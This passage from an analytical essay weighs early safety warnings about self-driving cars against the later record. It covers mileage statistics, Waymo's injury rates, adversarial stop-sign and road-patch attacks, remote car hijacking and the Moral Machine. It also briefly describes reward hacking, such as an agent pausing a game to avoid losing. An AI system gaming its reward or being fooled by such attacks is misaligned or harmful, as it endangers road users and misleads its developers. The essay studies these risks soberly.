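All of these calculations assume a constant rate *r*, but Waymo's 271 million miles include many software releases and at least two generations of hardware. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested, and that each new version needs some road testing of its own. Koopman similarly told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update.

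Waymo replies that safety researchers routinely group different versions of a technology, and even different manufacturers, to measure its overall effect. This is reasonable for measuring what the fleet has done so far, but less so for predicting what the next release will do.

If the mile count restarted with each software release, proof about deaths would be impossible. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet needs more than 15 months to cover the required 275 million miles, and no release lasts that long. Injury rates can be tested sooner. In the 24 million miles that a release covers if it stays in use for six weeks, human drivers would have about 90 injury crashes, and a release as good as Waymo's average would have about 16. The company can see such a difference well before it replaces the release, but outsiders can't because companies may withhold the software version from their crash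 reports.

A bad release would barely change the pooled total. If the latest 24 million miles had produced injury crashes at twice the usual rate, there would have been 16 more, and Waymo's overall reduction would have fallen from 82 to about 81 per cent.

Still, Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark at 170 million miles, and again at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). The figure remained 82 per cent at 271 million, so the reduction over the most recent 100 million miles must have been roughly 80 to 84 per cent, if the benchmark did not change much. Successive releases have evidently not made ordinary driving much more dangerous.

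New cities raise the same problem. Human injury rates in the benchmark range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, but Waymo's range only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. This suggests that Waymo's record transfers fairly well between the five cities it has tried. None of them gets much snow, so miles driven there are little help in predicting how the cars will drive in a northern winter.

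Insurers use a compromise called credibility weighting, which gives partial weight to miles driven elsewhere. They estimate the rate in a new city as *Z* times the local rate plus (1 − *Z*) times the rate elsewhere, and raise *Z* from 0 towards 1 as local miles accumulate. The method works only if the new city resembles the old ones, which someone has to judge before the local data exist.

### A good average and repeated recalls

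Waymo's low injury rate is consistent with its recalls because most of the recalls followed events in which nobody was hurt, such as driving into floodwater or past a stopped school bus. The injury-rate comparison also leaves out events in closed freeway lanes because it covers only surface streets.

A recall can also concern a defect that injures people but is too rare to change the average much. A defect that caused one injury crash per 10 million miles would have caused about 27 by now, and any regulator would want it fixed. Yet it would raise Waymo's rate only from 0.67 to 0.77 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would be 80 per cent instead of 82.

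Raw crash counts can make a growing fleet look less safe even when its crash rate is falling. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet there grew, while the rate per mile fell.

### Learning from a fleet that grows

In a discussion on the safety engineers' mailing list in December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones called Kalra and Paddock's 400-year estimate silly, because they had assumed only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, the same 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how a company could justify putting cars on the road in large numbers, while Jones was describing how to find out afterwards whether it had been justified. Most large airliners have turned out to be safe, but a regulator has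 the difficult task of telling in advance whether a new model is one of the exceptions.

A company can avoid some of this difficulty by growing slowly. Suppose a small fleet drives 5 million miles. Even if it killed people at ten times the human rate, it would cause about half a death on average. Over the same distance, a fleet no better than human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes by Waymo's benchmark, while one with Waymo's actual rate would have three or four. The chance that a fleet no better than human drivers would have four or fewer is less than 1 in 20,000. The company can therefore show that its cars are far better than human drivers at avoiding injuries before it exposes the public to much risk of death, and then expand.

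Koopman and Wagner proposed this kind of staged expansion, although they were mainly thinking of adding harder driving conditions. Kalra and Paddock also recommended pilot studies, along with rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. But neither pair gave much sense of how informative the early stages could be. Kalra and Paddock's best-known examples concern a car that is 20 per cent better than human drivers, and showing such an improvement in injuries takes 161 million miles. Showing an 80 per cent improvement takes only about 8 million miles, and Kusano and colleagues found an improvement of that size at 7.1 million.

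Expanding a fleet in stages has limits as a method of validation, because a small fleet cannot reveal failures that occur only at a larger scale. For example, Waymo's practice of asking remote staff about dark traffic lights worked well until a blackout stalled more than 1,500 cars. Each stage also uses the public as test subjects. A later RAND report argued for introducing the cars early, even if they were only slightly safer than human drivers, because experience would improve them sooner and save more lives in the long run. Strigini pointed out that this shifts risk from future road users to present ones. These include pedestrians, who, unlike passengers, cannot decline to take part.

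### The verdict on the claim

The claim about testing before launch was correct. No company has demonstrated a low death rate by test driving before removing the human driver, and Waymo does not claim to have done so. It uses its safety case to decide whether a release is ready, and the crash comparison only to check that decision afterwards. Even now, at an average of 25 mph, its fleet has driven for about 11 million hours, or 1 per cent of Koopman and Wagner's billion hours.

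Unlike most of the early warnings, this one included numbers. These were less likely to be wrong than a forecast of crashes, because they follow by arithmetic from the human death rate. A company could have refuted the practical conclusion only with an enormous test fleet or a very convincing safety case, and neither was likely. Because the claim is about what evidence can establish rather than how a car fails, it is neither a hazard match nor a mechanism match.

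Mileage can provide substantial evidence about injuries, although some readers took the RAND report to mean that it could never show much. It still provides little evidence about deaths or about any software release that has just reached the road.

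## Warnings with few matching failures, and how rival forecasts did

The claim about test miles held up, but some of the best-known warnings from the same period so far have no clear match in the public record of crashes, recalls and investigations. Researchers and officials made these warnings between 2015 and 2018, about altered road signs, hijacked cars, cars forced to choose whom to kill, and learning agents that cheat or experiment dangerously.

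### Altered road signs

The first adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) were digital images. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, showed that altering a real object could also fool a network. They put graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier misread it in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

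Eykholt and colleagues built the classifier themselves, and it labelled pictures already cropped to the sign. A car also needs a detector to find the sign in the whole scene, and their study did not cover detectors.

The warning about altered road signs spread quickly. Schneier's *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017) brought it to a large security audience, and the AI Incident Database includes a press report on the research, IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017). Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 AI safety papers and found that adversarial attacks formed one of four main clusters of vocabulary but ranked only sixth of eight risk types by number of papers.

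Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) published a rebuttal almost at once, titled *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They printed altered stop signs and photographed them from two distances. A standard detector found the most effectively altered signs 45 per cent as often as unaltered ones at half a metre, and 96 per cent as often at 1.5 metres. The researchers suggested that adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact". But the test was rough, since the detector found only 28 per cent of the unaltered signs at the longer distance. The alterations were also of an older type, not designed to work from many distances.

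In October 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* reported that two standard detectors could read the signs that Eykholt's team had altered. By December, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) had described signs that fooled both detectors, though the changes had to be large.

Later studies examined whether fooling a detector leads to a traffic violation. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested published attacks in a simulation that included tracking, planning and braking. The attacks hid the stop sign from the detector about 45 per cent of the time on average, yet the simulated car never ran it at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The attacks worked badly at the distances where the car had to start braking. At 30 mph it needed about 15 metres to brake,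 and between 15 and 20 metres away one detector still found the altered sign in 90.4 per cent of frames. If frames were independent, that detector would miss the sign in three frames in a row less than once in 1,000 attempts. When the researchers redesigned the attacks around the whole system, the violation rate rose by around 70 per cent.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried to hide signs from four car models on sale in the United States. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The average success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with 51.6 per cent in the original papers on these attacks.

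The cars probably resisted the attacks because they keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. Suppose a car has 20 chances to detect a stop sign, and an attack works on 90 per cent of them. The sign stays hidden only if the attack works all 20 times, which happens on 12 per cent of approaches (0.9²⁰). The same memory makes a car more vulnerable to fake signs, because a single false detection is enough. A fake sign that worked on 10 per cent of chances would register on 88 per cent of approaches. UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, warned about both kinds of attack, but the tests on the four car models covered only hidden signs.

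*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) made the best argument that the danger of adversarial examples was overrated. Anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, with no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a safe car must cope with missing ones anyway.

Future cars may still be vulnerable to printed patches. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested newer planners that use one network to turn camera images into a driving path. A printed patch raised the share of cases in which one planner came dangerously close to a collision from 4.9 to 22.8 per cent. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which patches on the road surface steered a lane-centring system out of its lane before a driver could react. Both results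 come from research settings, but neither attack depends on a sign that the car might have stored in memory.

### Hijacking a moving car

In July 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee on a highway, with a journalist at the wheel. Fortune (2015) reported that they could send commands to its steering, brakes and transmission through the entertainment system. A notice from CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, quotes a more limited account, in which they could control the steering only in reverse. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The following year the FBI's internet crime centre (IC3) issued a public warning, *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*.

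Fiat Chrysler said in 2015 that it knew of no real-world case of a criminal hacking its vehicles remotely. Tamás Pentz of the security firm PCA made a similar point about the industry in *Hackers podem tomar o controle do seu carro com um ataque cibernético?* (McManus, 2026), saying that most vulnerabilities appear only in research because criminals either lack the means to exploit them or would gain too little.

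Criminals do attack cars when it pays. Thieves stole a security researcher's car in 2023 by reaching its electronics through the wiring behind a headlight. In January 2026 hackers attacked the Russian car-alarm company Delta, and some owners could not unlock or start their cars with its app. Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* (2026) argues that disabled fleets and stolen data are more realistic threats than a stranger steering a car into a wall. The robotaxi outages in San Francisco and Wuhan support this by showing how much disruption a central failure can cause even without an attacker.

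Public demonstrations can make hijacking look easier than it is. In 2026 the Australian programme *Four Corners* showed researchers interfering with a BYD pickup. Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026) later explained that the researchers had simulated the remote access a manufacturer already has and had not studied how an outsider would get it.

### Choosing whom to hit

The Moral Machine was an online game in which players decided which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018, after collecting nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players tended to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. Few studies of self-driving cars have received as much publicity.

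In the crashes that investigators have examined in depth, the software did not compare possible victims and choose between them. It usually had far too little information to do so. Uber's car never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Cruise's car did not register that a woman was underneath it.

A real dilemma requires several unlikely things at once. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that once in 10 million miles a car meets an emergency it cannot escape by braking, that one in 100 of these emergencies leaves only two paths with a person in each, and that the software identifies both people in time in half of those cases. The car would face a dilemma once in 2 billion miles, and Waymo's cars would have had about a 13 per cent chance of meeting one in their first 271 million miles. Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's project, said in 2016 that the team had yet to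 encounter such a problem and that the answer would almost always be to brake hard.

Engineers do weigh one harm against another when designing self-driving cars, but in less dramatic ways, and they settle these trade-offs in advance for thousands of situations. Waymo's software assigned too low a damage score to a utility pole, and Uber accepted more risk to pedestrians in exchange for fewer false alarms. The game did not cover such trade-offs. It can fairly be described as a survey of public values rather than a forecast, but much of the public discussion treated the dilemma as an urgent obstacle to putting the cars on the road.

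### Agents that cheat or experiment

Reward hacking and unsafe exploration, two of the problems listed by Amodei and colleagues, mainly concern reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards. In their example of unsafe exploration, a cleaning robot experimenting with mopping might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They acknowledged that some of their problems made sense only for this kind of learning.

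There was already evidence of reward hacking in simulations. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, mention an agent that rode a bicycle in circles around its target and another that paused a game to avoid losing. (The second author's name is evidently a joke.)

Robotaxis on public roads do not generally learn by trial and error as they drive. Companies train the software beforehand, on recordings and in simulation, and then install a fixed version, so the conditions for unsafe exploration are mostly absent. In an exception in 2018, Alex Kendall and colleagues at the British company Wayve let a real car learn to follow a lane. They contained the danger by using a safety driver and a 250-metre stretch of road. The car's reward was the distance it covered before the driver intervened.

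Reward hacking would be harder to rule out. A planner could learn to exploit a flaw in a simulator, such as simulated drivers who always brake for it. On the road, this would look like an ordinary misjudgement of another driver. Waymo reported that its cars may have given too much weight to other freeway hazards when they entered closed lanes, but it did not say whether engineers set those priorities or the software learned them.

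### Overrated, prevented or undetected

A warning may have no matching incidents because the danger was small, because defences worked, or because nobody could recognise the incidents that occurred. The relevant evidence differs from warning to warning.

| Warning | Most likely reason for the silence | Evidence that would change this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered signs | Attacks rarely work on whole cars, and easier sabotage exists | Reliable attacks on several current models, or altered signs found at crash scenes |
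| Remote hijacking | Little profit, and several layers of defence | Criminal use of a flaw that reaches the steering or brakes |
| Forced choices | The situation is extremely rare | Company logs in which the planner compared two groups of people |
| Unsafe exploration | Developers keep trial and error off public roads | A fleet that learns by trial and error while carrying passengers |
| Reward hacking | Unknown | Training records that link a road failure to a flawed reward |

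Tests of commercial systems suggest that the danger from altered signs was overrated. A car's ability to remember signs gives some protection, but there is no evidence that carmakers added it in response to the research.

The Jeep recall, by contrast, was a direct response to the warning. But researchers keep finding ways into cars, which would be surprising if good defences were the main reason for the lack of hijackings. University of Gothenburg's *Your car’s weakest spot may not be in the car* describes a shift from the car's own computers towards apps and cloud services among 413 vulnerabilities reported between 2022 and 2024. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* reports flaws that also let an intruder start the engine. Most such flaws don't give control of a moving car, so internal barriers may matter a great deal.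 Still, Pentz's explanation that attackers have little to gain fits this record better than the idea that cars have become hard to enter.

Poor detection limits what anyone can conclude from a lack of reported cases. If investigators recognised one in ten crashes caused by an altered sign, there would be a 12 per cent chance that they had missed all of the first 20. That chance would fall below 5 per cent only at 29 crashes. Federal crash reports have no question about sign tampering, and companies can withhold the narrative. Investigators could cheaply reduce the uncertainty by keeping the camera images from every crash in which a car ignored a sign.

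In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed a broader sample of 92 entries in the AI Incident Database. They found some malicious intent in eight, none of which involved a car. The database depends on press reports, so it would miss subtle sabotage too.

### Launch dates and safety promises

Car companies were making forecasts of their own at the time, and theirs had dates.

| Company and date | Forecast | What happened |
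| --- | --- | --- |
| Ford, August 2016 | Driverless ride-hailing in 2021 | Its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 without a driverless public service |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Most rides in self-driving cars within five years | Human drivers still gave almost all rides in 2021 |
| Tesla, October 2016 | A coast-to-coast drive without intervention by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the deadline |
| General Motors, November 2017 | A large robotaxi service in 2019 | Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 |
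| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar robotaxis in two years of production from 2020 | Its whole fleet was 4,488 vehicles in November 2026 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | An estimated 1,000 in October 2026 |

All six forecasts in the table were too optimistic. People remember spectacular misses, so the table may exaggerate how inaccurate such forecasts were on average. Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, earlier than many sceptics expected.

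The early agendas gave no dates, so they cannot be judged on timing. But a reader who took Koopman and Wagner's list of unsolved problems seriously in 2016 would have been right to doubt most of these launches. The list would have been less useful for predicting that driverless taxis would be common in several American cities ten years later.

The safety promises have had mixed results. In October 2016 Tesla said its new cars had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves much more safely than a person. In January 2025 Elon Musk conceded that people who had bought Full Self-Driving would need an upgrade even if their cars had a later computer than those 2016 cars had. Strong evidence now supports Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers, as measured by injuries on city streets. None of the agendas predicted a gain of that size, because they were about what could go wrong.

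### Yampolskiy's rule

Yampolskiy's 2016 timeline lists 16 AI failures from 1959 onwards, including a fatal self-driving crash. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker drew a general rule from these failures: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." They used it to generate eight predictions, none of them about cars. They predicted, for example, that joke-writing software would sometimes not be funny, that AI doctors would misdiagnose some patients in ways a human would not, and that a Mars robot would fall into a crater.

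The rule is almost certainly right about driving, but it is too general to be of much use. It implied that Waymo's cars would eventually fail at floods, school buses, lane closures and every other part of driving, so it cannot count as a mechanism match.

They predicted that AI failures would become more frequent and more severe in proportion to AI's capability. Ten of the 16 failures they listed date from 2015 and 2016, which they took as a sign of exponential growth. But a list like this also grows when journalists pay more attention to AI and when more people use it. They didn't specify whether they meant the total number of failures or the rate. In driving, total incidents have risen with fleet size, but Waymo's reduction in injury crashes stayed at 82 per cent as its mileage grew from 170 million to 271 million, so the forecast looks wrong for harm per mile.

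### The federal guidance

NHTSA published its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* in September 2016. The agency asked companies to describe how they had dealt with 15 areas, including cybersecurity, the operational design domain, falling back to a minimal risk condition, and behaviour after a crash. In 2017 it cut the list to 12 by dropping privacy, ethics and registration, and in 2018 it published a third document that kept the voluntary approach.

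This guidance included several hazards that the agendas had omitted or barely mentioned. It said makers of Level 2 systems should assess the risk of driver complacency, although it came out four months after the Williston crash. It also said driverless cars should be able to handle roadworks and police officers directing traffic. In 2016 it called for companies to update their safety assessments after significant software changes.

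The 2017 version of the guidance suggested that, depending on how severe a crash was, a car might move to a safe place off the road. Cruise's car tried to do this in 2023 after misjudging a collision. The guidance counts as a hazard match because it addressed behaviour after a crash, but it did not warn that the car might misjudge what it had hit.

The policy drew on a list of 28 driving skills from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Waymo's 2017 safety report added 19 more, including responding to school buses and driving around unexpected road closures. Waymo therefore knew about both hazards eight or nine years before the recalls, but knowing to test a situation evidently does not ensure that the tests cover the right versions of it.

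### How much a hazard analysis covers

Engineers also have structured methods for finding hazards before an accident. One is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed from her view of safety as a control problem. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every control action, they then ask what would happen if it were:

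- missing when needed;
- given when it should not be;
- too early, too late or out of order;
- stopped too soon or continued too long.

Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could arise. The method suits remote assistance well. An agent who wrongly permits a car to pass a school bus has given a command that should have been withheld, and an operator overwhelmed during a blackout gives a command too late. Anyone applying the method in 2017 would first have had to include the remote staff in the diagram. Asim Abdulkhaleq and colleagues applied STPA to a fully automated vehicle that year, and comparing their results with the later recalls would be a good test of the method.

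In *Validating FMEA Output against Incident Learning Data* (2015), Yang, Cao and colleagues made a measurement of this kind for the planning of a precise form of radiotherapy. A team used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), going through the process step by step and asking how each step could fail, and identified 63 possible failures. The researchers compared these with 33 near misses that the department had recorded over two and a half years.

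| | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Failures in both the analysis and the records | 20 |
| Recorded near misses that the analysis had omitted | 13 |
| Failures in the analysis with no recorded near miss | 43 |

The analysis covered 61 per cent of the near misses, and those it omitted tended to be less severe. Sixty-eight per cent of its warnings (43) had no match in the records, but many of the events they described could still happen. These results may make the method look better than it is, because the near misses had already happened in the same department and some of the team might have remembered them. The results also show that a high share of unmatched warnings is normal for a careful analysis.

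The risks an analysis finds depend heavily on the method and the people. Potts and colleagues (2014) had a clinic for patients on blood thinners examined by two methods on the same day. One found 61 risks and the other 72. Each missed more than half of what the other found, so they had at most 30 in common. If the methods worked independently and every risk was equally easy to find, there were at least 146 risks in total (61 × 72 ÷ 30), and neither method found half of them. The risks they found also overlapped little with those staff had identified from earlier incidents.

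The evidence from driving is less discouraging about the choice of method. Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied FMEA and STPA to a collision-avoidance system and found that both identified almost all the same types of hazard. But they didn't compare the results with later crashes, so both methods could have missed the same hazards.

### An old checklist from the chemical industry

The early agendas deserve little credit for foresight if a generic checklist would have done as well. A suitable checklist for comparison is the process safety rule that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued in 1992 for plants that handle dangerous chemicals. It has 14 elements and does not mention machine learning.

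| Later failure | Nearest requirement in the 1992 rule | Best result among the early agendas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers stopped supervising Autopilot | Consider human factors | Mechanism match |
| Waymo cars did not recognise closed ramps in Phoenix | Set operating limits and plan for deviations | Mechanism match |
| Uber's prediction relied on one uncertain classification | None | Mechanism match |
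| An update sent Waymo cars past school buses | Review every change before making it | Hazard match |
| Cruise's car moved off after a collision | Have a procedure for restarting after an emergency shutdown | Hazard match |
| A blackout overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff | Plan for emergencies | Hazard match at best |
| Uber rarely checked its operators | Train staff and audit compliance | No match |

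The old rule and the agendas each cover hazards that at least loosely match six of the seven failures. The rule does better on management and the agendas on perception. The rule has fewer irrelevant entries than one might expect, though its welding permits have no obvious relevance to robotaxis.

This comparison favors the rule, because someone who knows about the Cruise crash can easily read it into a line about restarting a chemical plant, and "Plan for emergencies" would match almost any disaster. None of the rule's entries describes how a driving system would fail, so it has no mechanism matches. The agendas have three here, one of them taken from human-factors research.

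A company in 2017 would have done best to use both the checklist and the agendas. It could have used the checklist to ask who reviewed updates, who watched the operators and what happened when the power went out, and the agendas to understand why a trained network might see a closed ramp, fail to recognise it and drive on.
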